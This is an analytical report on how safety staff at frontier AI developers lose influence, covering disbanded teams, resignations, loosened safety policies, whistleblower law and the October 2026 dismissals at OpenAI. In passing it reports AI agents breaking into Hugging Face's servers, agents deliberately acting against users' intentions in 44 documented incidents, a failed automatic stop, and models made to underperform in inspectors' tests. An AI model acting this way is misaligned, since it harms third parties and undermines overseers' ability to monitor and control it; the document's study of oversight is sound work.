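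Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team in two steps. The team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles and had about 30 members in 2020, according to a March 2023 report by Platformer, a technology newsletter. In October 2022, Microsoft transferred all but about seven members, and an executive told the team that senior leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft laid off the remaining members about five months later. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams.

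Other large companies made similar changes. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to the group building generative AI products. Wired reported two months later that Google was splitting up the team that reviewed new AI projects against the company's principles, after the team's leader left.

A person who moves from a central safety team to a product group may run the same tests as before, but the head of the product now decides what they work on and has a say in their pay. Central teams also learn of problems in many products, while someone who works on only one may not notice that others have the same fault.

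### Losing the person in charge

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry and moved him to reasoning research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by April 2025 for a hands-on job in the company's health work, and later became head of recruiting. OpenAI advertised for a new head in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. It dissolved the team the same year.

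None of these moves was obviously a punishment. Candela, for example, said he was glad to be building things again. But the job involves telling senior colleagues that a model isn't ready, and a new head will usually need time to learn which of them will listen and what earlier heads had already agreed with them. After Candela left the post, the company spent months looking for a replacement.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving. He had held the post since 2024, when his predecessor left to co-found a startup. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, placed his departure in a long series of safety exits and disbanded teams. The departure followed the merger of safety and research under Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive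 Departure* (2026). OpenAI therefore at least chose a leader with a background in safety.

Google's Ethical AI team lost both of its leaders within three months. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian? (2025)* recounts that in late 2020, a manager insisted that researchers retract a paper on the dangers of large language models or take their names off it. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the team, set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she says it fired her. In February 2021, the company dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for breaking its security rules by moving files outside the company. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees later cited Gebru's departure as evidence of the risk they were taking, so her departure may have made others more cautious about raising problems.

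At a developer with very few safety staff, two or three departures can matter a great deal because they leave fewer employees who might object to a launch. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team had announced their departures in the weeks before users began generating sexualised images of real people with the company's chatbot, Grok. Their reasons for leaving were unclear, and they might not have been able to prevent the images even if they had stayed.

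### Too little time

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

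Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the company's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to change the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. Staff who spend all their time preparing for the next launch have little time to question how the company prepares.

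OpenAI's management agreed with Robinson about the pace of development. In the July memo announcing the new structure, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had fallen greatly. Chen concluded that safety staff needed to work more closely with researchers, while Robinson concluded that developers should borrow methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and wait for better science before building much more capable systems.

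The disagreement is partly about what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a model, learning from how people use it and then improving the safeguards. Millions of users will find faults that no test would have revealed, but this approach works badly for mistakes that nobody can undo. Robinson argued that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single nuclear meltdown, yet developers take less care than nuclear engineers do.

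His main complaint is about culture, which is harder for outsiders to check than a missed test. OpenAI had disclosed the incidents he pointed to, such as the attack on Hugging Face and an automatic stop that failed. The company replied to the essay that it was working more with outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Its decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra supports the second point.

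Metcalf and colleagues describe a related danger, using the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. NASA engineers and managers followed their procedures but kept accepting signs of trouble because earlier flights had gone well. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. OpenAI's staff may have done something similar in June 2026, when they advised against stopping the cybersecurity evaluation.

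Companies that are short of time can also remove people from the review. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of new features' risks to privacy and society. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new and complex issues. That may be a reasonable use of reviewers' time, but it relies on product teams to recognise and describe the risks accurately when they also want to launch the feature.

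### Changing the promise

Even a safety team with enough staff and time will lose influence if the company changes the rule the team enforces. In 2018, for example, after thousands of employees protested against Google's work on a Pentagon drone project, the company published AI principles that ruled out building weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The employees whose protest had led to the promise had no formal say in its removal.

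Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a harder case. Since 2023, the policy had set required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. If the company could not provide them, it would hold the model back and, if necessary, stop training more capable ones. However, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer was already creating a serious risk without comparable safeguards.

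In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the stricter security standard in the policy, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under that standard. The standard no longer required the company to stop some sophisticated attacks by its own employees. Such attacks are very hard to prevent, so the change may have been sensible, but a security specialist who had been arguing for stronger protection against insiders could no longer cite the policy.

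Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further:

| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Hold the model back and, if necessary, pause training | No general duty to pause; the company would delay if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Strictest safeguards | Anthropic must provide them alone | Some become recommendations for the whole industry |
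| Future safety work | Requirements that apply when a model crosses a threshold | A public roadmap of goals, with Anthropic reporting its own progress |
| Public account of risk | Reports linked mainly to particular models | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the evidence was rarely clear enough to persuade others to act. Governments had also done less to regulate AI than the company had hoped when it wrote the original policy. And one company alone might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, such as security that could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

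Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. He later told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors went ahead. The person responsible for enforcing the old policy therefore seems to have supported loosening it, rather than being overruled by executives.

Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told Time that he saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

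The old promise to pause would also have mattered most when rivals were moving quickly, because a company then has something to lose by pausing. Anthropic gave that same situation as a reason for dropping the promise. The original policy had an exception for competitors' behaviour, but it was narrower than a general freedom to continue.

Before the change, an Anthropic evaluator who found that a required safeguard was missing could say that the policy ruled out a release. Now the evaluator has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that the overall case for proceeding is weak. But the change also has advantages for staff. Firm rules can distort testing, because staff who know that a bad result will stop the company have a reason to doubt it. Regular Risk Reports also give staff more occasions to put a concern in writing, and outside reviewers may then take it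 up.

A minor update in April 2026 stated explicitly that Anthropic could pause whenever it saw fit. The company paused some training that summer, and Amodei's later call for an industry-wide slowdown is consistent with its view that a pause by one company achieves little. But the freedom to pause gives employees nothing to enforce if executives decide against it.

California's SB 53 does little to prevent this kind of change. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. An employee who wants to resist can at least read those reasons and point out any that are false, since the law also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

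### How much do the departures prove?

Companies have a reasonable argument for moving safety staff closer to the people who build their products. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because their suggestions could still change its direction. Their worst conflicts came from late reviews. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems in OpenAI's July reorganisation, and the new structure clearly did not silence her. Less than three months later, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and she explained the decision.

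Elon Musk has defended a more extreme version of this idea. After former employees criticised safety at xAI in February 2026, he replied that safety was everyone's job and dismissed separate safety departments as a way to reassure outsiders. Some safety departments probably exist mainly for show, as Edelman's work on symbolic compliance would suggest. But if safety is everyone's job, each product manager decides how much time to spend on it, and nobody is responsible for noticing if they all spend very little. A company can avoid this by placing safety staff in product groups while keeping a smaller central team that checks their work and reports to someone outside those groups.

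People also often leave AI companies for money or a more interesting project. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic. So a list of safety researchers who have left is weak evidence without a comparison to departures among other staff.

Staff losses at OpenAI in 2024 look unusually heavy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left within the year. That was one critic's estimate for a group of about 30 people, but Fortune also named eight researchers who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. Losing half a team in a few months is also much faster than losing a third of recruits in two years.

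Some resignation statements are more useful to outsiders than others. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, left in February 2026 over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She was concerned that advertising would give OpenAI a strong reason to abandon its promises about how the advertisements would work (Tech Brew, 2026). Outsiders can check in a year or two whether OpenAI has kept those promises. The same month, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). He did not say which actions he meant, so outsiders can learn little from his letter except that a senior insider was unhappy.

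Former employees who speak publicly and current employees are both biased samples of the people who know how a company works. Those who leave and speak out are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, and some go on to work for a competitor or campaign for regulation. Those who stay may own shares, and may have joined because they already trusted the company's leaders. When current employees tell an interviewer that managers welcome discussion of risk, they may be right, but anyone who found otherwise may already have left.

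Departures also change which companies have influential safety staff. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Their moves may have strengthened Anthropic's safety work, but they left OpenAI with fewer senior people to argue for caution, and the public is exposed to both companies' models.

Kokotajlo described the 2024 departures as people giving up individually. The lack of coordination probably reduced their effect, since employees' joint threat to resign, which brought Altman back in 2023, had worked much better. A company can replace researchers who leave one at a time, and each resignation removes someone who might have joined a collective threat later. In six of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, participants raised the fear that AI could make human researchers less relevant or put them out of work. If it does, a company will lose less when its safety researchers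 resign, even if they all leave at once.

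## What happens when staff take concerns outside?

A safety researcher who cannot persuade management may resign, as many have, or tell someone outside the company. In early 2024, OpenAI's contracts could make speaking out very expensive, even for people who had already left. Legislators have since given employees of AI companies some protection, but it depends heavily on whom they tell. A researcher is in a fairly strong legal position when taking a concern to California's attorney general, but may have no protection when taking it to a journalist or an independent evaluator.

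### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had given up his shares so that he could criticise the company in future. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) put their value at nearly $2 million.

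The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed, Vox reported at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was quiet because they were content or because they had signed. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, and by that July it said it was revising its contracts, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024).

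In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously for fear of reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough, as quoted in CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

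They asked companies to drop agreements that barred criticism about risks, and to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record. Fifteen months later, California enacted some of these requests, but left out the independent organisation and the right to go public.

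### Whom does California protect?

Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or using contracts to stop them from reporting it. According to the text on FindLaw, these employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem.

The law calls these people "covered employees" and defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, though a court might read the definition more narrowly. Contractors do not qualify, even though developers often hire them to probe models for weaknesses. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among legislators'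 changes to the bill.

A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), such a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

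These limits exclude some serious dangers. Suppose an engineer believes criminals will use a new model to attack a series of hospitals, killing hundreds of patients. The warning might not qualify on either ground, because people would be directing the attacks and the deaths would come from many incidents. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but would still have to estimate casualties before knowing whether the law offers any protection.

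California's general whistleblower law partly fills the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a product manager who reports that the company skipped a promised test is reporting a violation of law. If a company promises very little in its framework, its employees have fewer such violations to report.

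Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on their response, and share all reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone a report accuses. This should help directors who otherwise depend on executives for information. However, LawAI warns that a company may be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, since few people will have known the facts, and the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

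**Proving retaliation.** In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can seldom tell who is right in such disputes. SB 53 makes them easier for employees to win. The employee must show that a protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This would help the executive only if her objections counted as protected reports, and concerns about children's safety may fall well short of SB 53's threshold.

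A judge can also order temporary relief while a case continues, and must consider whether the employer's conduct is frightening other employees into silence. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. But the civil penalty is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for SB 53's stricter duties, takes in that much in less than eleven minutes. Such a company would probably worry more about a lawsuit that forced it to hand over internal records.

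Protection from dismissal also does not guarantee that anyone will act on the report. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no illegal conduct.

### The federal bill and the European directive

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI staff across the United States, but it has not passed. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger, and it would protect reports to members of Congress.

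An employee would file a complaint with the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to its phrase about failing to respond appropriately, because an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. They also want the bill to protect staff who report breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53, and to mention shares and visas explicitly. An employee might accept losing a salary but stay silent to keep a large shareholding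 or the right to live in the country.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July.

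Congress could also weaken existing protection. According to the office of one of its sponsors, a House package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The package's original draft had its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on Californian staff would depend on what remained in the final text.

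The EU's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and their staff as well as employees. LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, it also protects family members, which matters when both members of a couple work in the industry. Staff can report through the company's own channel or directly to an authority. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for such reports in November 2025.

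The directive even protects some people who go public, for example if they reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger. It covers reports of breaches of law, not warnings about danger as such. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a grave danger will often be breaking the law. The larger problem is that national courts in Europe enforce the directive, so a researcher working for an American company in San Francisco could find it very hard to use.

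| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees |
| California's general law | Any employee | Suspected violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Lawsuit, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
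| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, mishandled dangers, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors and their staff, among others | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Company channels and authorities; the public in some cases | Claims in national courts, where the employer must justify its action |

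### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and had dealings with people outside the company. They gave their side in an open letter to the company's overseers, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

Korbak studied monitorability, which is whether people can still detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. He was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had let examine its records after the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when. According to the Associated Press, he wrote on X that talking to METR was his job.

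Before joining OpenAI, Balesni helped found Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. He took part in the Hugging Face investigation and was working with other companies on a shared commitment to keep models monitorable. In an account quoted by KJZZ, he says the company told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

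Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and later helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, the IT department did not remove it when she asked, and her phone mixed the two inboxes. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

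The three also denied leaking information to The Information, a technology news outlet, about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said such a leak would have undermined their own work. They had heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve monitorability, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

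OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement on 9 October that Financial Express reproduces, the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company denied dismissing them for raising concerns or speaking out, and said it never dismisses anyone for that. It agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

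In these statements, OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, which policies they had broken, what the further breach of trust was, or whether all three had done the same thing. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. The newsletter thezvi, which is sceptical of OpenAI's account, accepts that a company can have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining a dismissal. But the three cannot easily answer an accusation that nobody has described to them, and outsiders cannot judge it.

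A similar question arose earlier, in 2024, when OpenAI reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for leaking information. He later said publicly that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that the company had objected to his taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that those concerns had led to his dismissal.

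The lack of detail affects the staff who remain, whichever account is right. If employees do not know which conversation or document got a colleague dismissed, the safest course is to avoid outside evaluators. Wang wrote on X that colleagues would draw this conclusion from the dismissals. OpenAI could reduce the fear, without discussing the three individuals, by publishing which information staff may give an evaluator and who can approve an exception.

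### Does the law cover talking to an evaluator?

The public record does not show what Korbak told METR, so we can't tell from it whether he has a legal claim. A hypothetical case makes the gap in the law clearer. Suppose a company assigns a safety researcher to help an outside nonprofit investigate an attack by one of its models. The researcher sends the nonprofit a log showing that the attack was worse than the company has admitted, and the company fires the researcher for sending it.

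The researcher is probably a covered employee under SB 53. The log may well disclose a violation of law, since breaking into another firm's servers is usually a crime and misleading the public about catastrophic risk can breach SB 53. The disclosure can qualify for protection even though the nonprofit already knew about the attack, because the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023) that a recipient's prior knowledge doesn't rule it out. Sending logs was part of the researcher's job, but the general law (also on FindLaw) protects disclosures made as part of an employee's duties.

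The claim then fails because an independent nonprofit is not on either law's list of recipients. It is not a government agency, a fellow employee or someone with authority over the researcher. A lawyer might argue that the company had made the nonprofit its investigator, so telling it was like telling a colleague with authority to investigate. But both laws refer to another employee, and a court would have to read "employee" very broadly to include a nonprofit. The general law also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, and the company could say that the log contained trade secrets.

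The researcher had permission to talk to the nonprofit, but an employer's permission is much weaker than a legal right because the employer usually decides afterwards what that permission covered. Employers in California can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason.

The researcher would have a better claim if they had also shown the log to a manager, a director or the attorney general, and that disclosure contributed to the dismissal. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and executives. Whether such conversations qualify would depend on their content. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor may not be specific enough, but a warning that staff could no longer detect a particular model planning an attack might be.

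The proposed federal act would not help the researcher in this example, because its list of recipients also omits private evaluators. The EU directive comes somewhat closer, since it allows a company to appoint a third party to run its internal reporting channel. A developer could appoint an evaluator, and staff could then report breaches to it with legal protection.

Like the researcher who shares the log, the nonprofit's staff who read it lack clear protection under current American law. They might notice that the developer had reported only its better test results, or had misrepresented its results to a regulator. Gitau and colleagues point out that such staff work for the evaluator and often have no job or contract with the developer, so the federal bill would not protect them from the developer either. LawAI finds the same gap in SB 53.

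Congress has had to close a similar gap in whistleblower protection before. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covered contractors' employees. For AI, Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone to whom a developer gives access, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or safety information.

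That would protect evaluators who report, but not employees who report to evaluators. Legislators could add evaluators with a written agreement to the list of recipients. Developers would object that this gives outsiders a claim on their secrets, and some might share less or require a lawyer at every meeting. Limiting the rule to safety information relevant to an investigation the company has already agreed to would meet much of that objection.

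### Asking for a commitment from outside

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI developers publicly asked for an external commitment that did not yet exist. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that automating AI research might make AI capabilities advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

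The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not call for an immediate pause. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode had also sponsored SB 53.

Reports give different totals because people kept signing. The statement's website listed 1,171 signatories on 29 July 2026. The Decoder reported more than 1,200, and Wang later put the total at 1,386, which she guessed was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. According to the letter from the three dismissed researchers, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

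Gold reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute, alongside other developers, to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was glad to see "broad agreement" on the need for tools to pace development, including the ability to slow it. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied by publication.

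The companies' warm response is not surprising, because their leaders had signed *Pacing the Frontier* too. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Two years earlier, some people had signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously. That letter asked employers to give up some control over their staff, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to act and required nothing of the companies in the meantime.

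The request still fits the earlier inequality. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival, so it gains a lot by breaking a promise to slow down. If its rivals have to slow down too, it gains less from breaking the promise, and an insider can more easily argue for keeping it. The statement is explicit that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

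Signatories did not necessarily want a slowdown, however. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, who had moved to the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many insiders take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that they would support any particular limit.

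### Staff as a source of treaty verification

An international agreement to pace AI development would need a way to detect cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments such as those of the United States and China might check on each other. Most of the methods are technical. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, or restrict data flow between groups of chips so that the groups could not easily train a large model together.

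Such methods can verify narrow claims about hardware or a particular model, and many need years of development. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI staff within a year. They also think staff could help verify whether a developer is keeping looser promises, such as its safety commitments.

Suppose a treaty requires a person to review every important step in automated AI research. Power meters and cameras would show that the chips were running, and the company's records would show a reviewer's approval for each step. But perhaps only an employee would know that reviewers spent four seconds on each approval and never rejected anything. Staff could also reveal a secret model that the company uses only internally, or report that colleagues had deliberately made a model perform badly in an inspector's test.

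Weapons inspectors and intelligence agencies have learned a great deal from insiders. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet biological research institute, defected to Britain and described a weapons programme far larger than Western governments had believed. Satellite photographs of the buildings could not show what the scientists inside were making.

Pasechnik had to leave his country to speak, and fear is the most obvious reason such a programme would fail. Scher and Thiergart call for guarantees of asylum, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews in neutral places with promises of privacy and safety. An engineer whose parents and children are still in the country may not trust those guarantees, so a serious programme would also have to protect families.

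Even a legal right to interview people may produce little information. In late 2002, the UN Security Council authorised inspectors to question Iraqi scientists in private, inside or outside the country. The first scientists they asked for private interviews in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at a government office. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of weapons, though many people had taken the scientists' reluctance as a sign that it was hiding them. A witness's fear or silence is therefore poor evidence of cheating.

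Informants can also lie. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used it in its case for war in 2003. Inspectors of AI developers could use a staff report to decide which data centre or record to examine next, and look for physical evidence before accusing anyone of a breach.

A government that planned to cheat would probably also limit how many people knew. It could split the work so that each engineer saw only a small part, and it could choose which staff met inspectors and coach them beforehand. Automation would make this easier, because a company whose AI systems did most of the research would have fewer people who could reveal the cheating.

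Governments would also have to pass laws that allow staff to talk to international inspectors and state in advance what they may disclose. None of the American protections lists an international inspector as a recipient of disclosures, and a researcher who described an unreleased model to foreign officials might break trade secret or national security law. Inspectors could then routinely interview many randomly chosen employees, so that an employer who learned of a disclosure could not easily tell who had made it.

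## How do insiders differ from officials and civil society?

An inspector who interviews an AI company's researchers has legal authority but little first-hand knowledge of the company, while the researchers have that knowledge but not much authority. Civil society (here, independent evaluators, campaign groups and journalists) normally has neither, though it can often publish what it learns without asking an employer. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, all three groups became involved, at very different times.

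### Five differences

| | Insiders | Officials | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can they see? | Models, logs and colleagues' messages, mostly in their own area | What companies must report, and what officials know to ask for | Public documents, leaks, and whatever a company chooses to show |
| What can they stop? | A test or a release, if the company has given them that power | A great deal, through regulators and courts, but slowly | Nothing directly |
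| Who can remove them? | Management, or whoever appoints the directors | Voters or senior officials | Their own boards and funders; a company can end their access |
| What protects them? | Whistleblower laws and scarce skills | Public office and legal powers | Free-speech law and a separate income |
| To whom do they answer? | Executives and the board | The public, through elections, legislatures and courts | Donors, members and readers |

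An employee can read a test log on the day a model produces it, but usually sees only one company and often only one team. Civil society sees much less inside any one company but can compare several. An employee of one company could not have compiled METR's May 2026 report on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which was based partly on information those companies had not made public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

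Staff with the right authority can stop a test within minutes. Officials can ultimately stop more, because a judge's order also binds the chief executive. But they first need evidence and a legal basis, and the company can appeal. A nonprofit has to persuade an executive, a regulator or a court to act.

Management can dismiss an employee without giving a reason. It cannot dismiss California's attorney general, whom voters elect, or the staff of the EU's AI Office, who work for the Commission. It cannot dismiss a nonprofit's researchers either, but it can end their access, which may be nearly as bad for an evaluator.

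Whistleblower laws mostly help employees after an employer has retaliated. Officials are more secure, since the public pays for their lawyers. Civil society groups are free to criticise a company but may have to pay to defend themselves. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing the groups. Such a demand is much harder for a group with a handful of staff to deal with than for a large company.

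Even an elected official has conflicting interests. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who sues one of those companies has to explain the lawsuit to voters who benefit from the AI boom.

### Models that outsiders never see

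Insiders have the greatest information advantage when a company uses a model without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that such internal deployment can also be riskier than a public release, because employees may use versions with fewer safeguards and let them do things no customer could, such as change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

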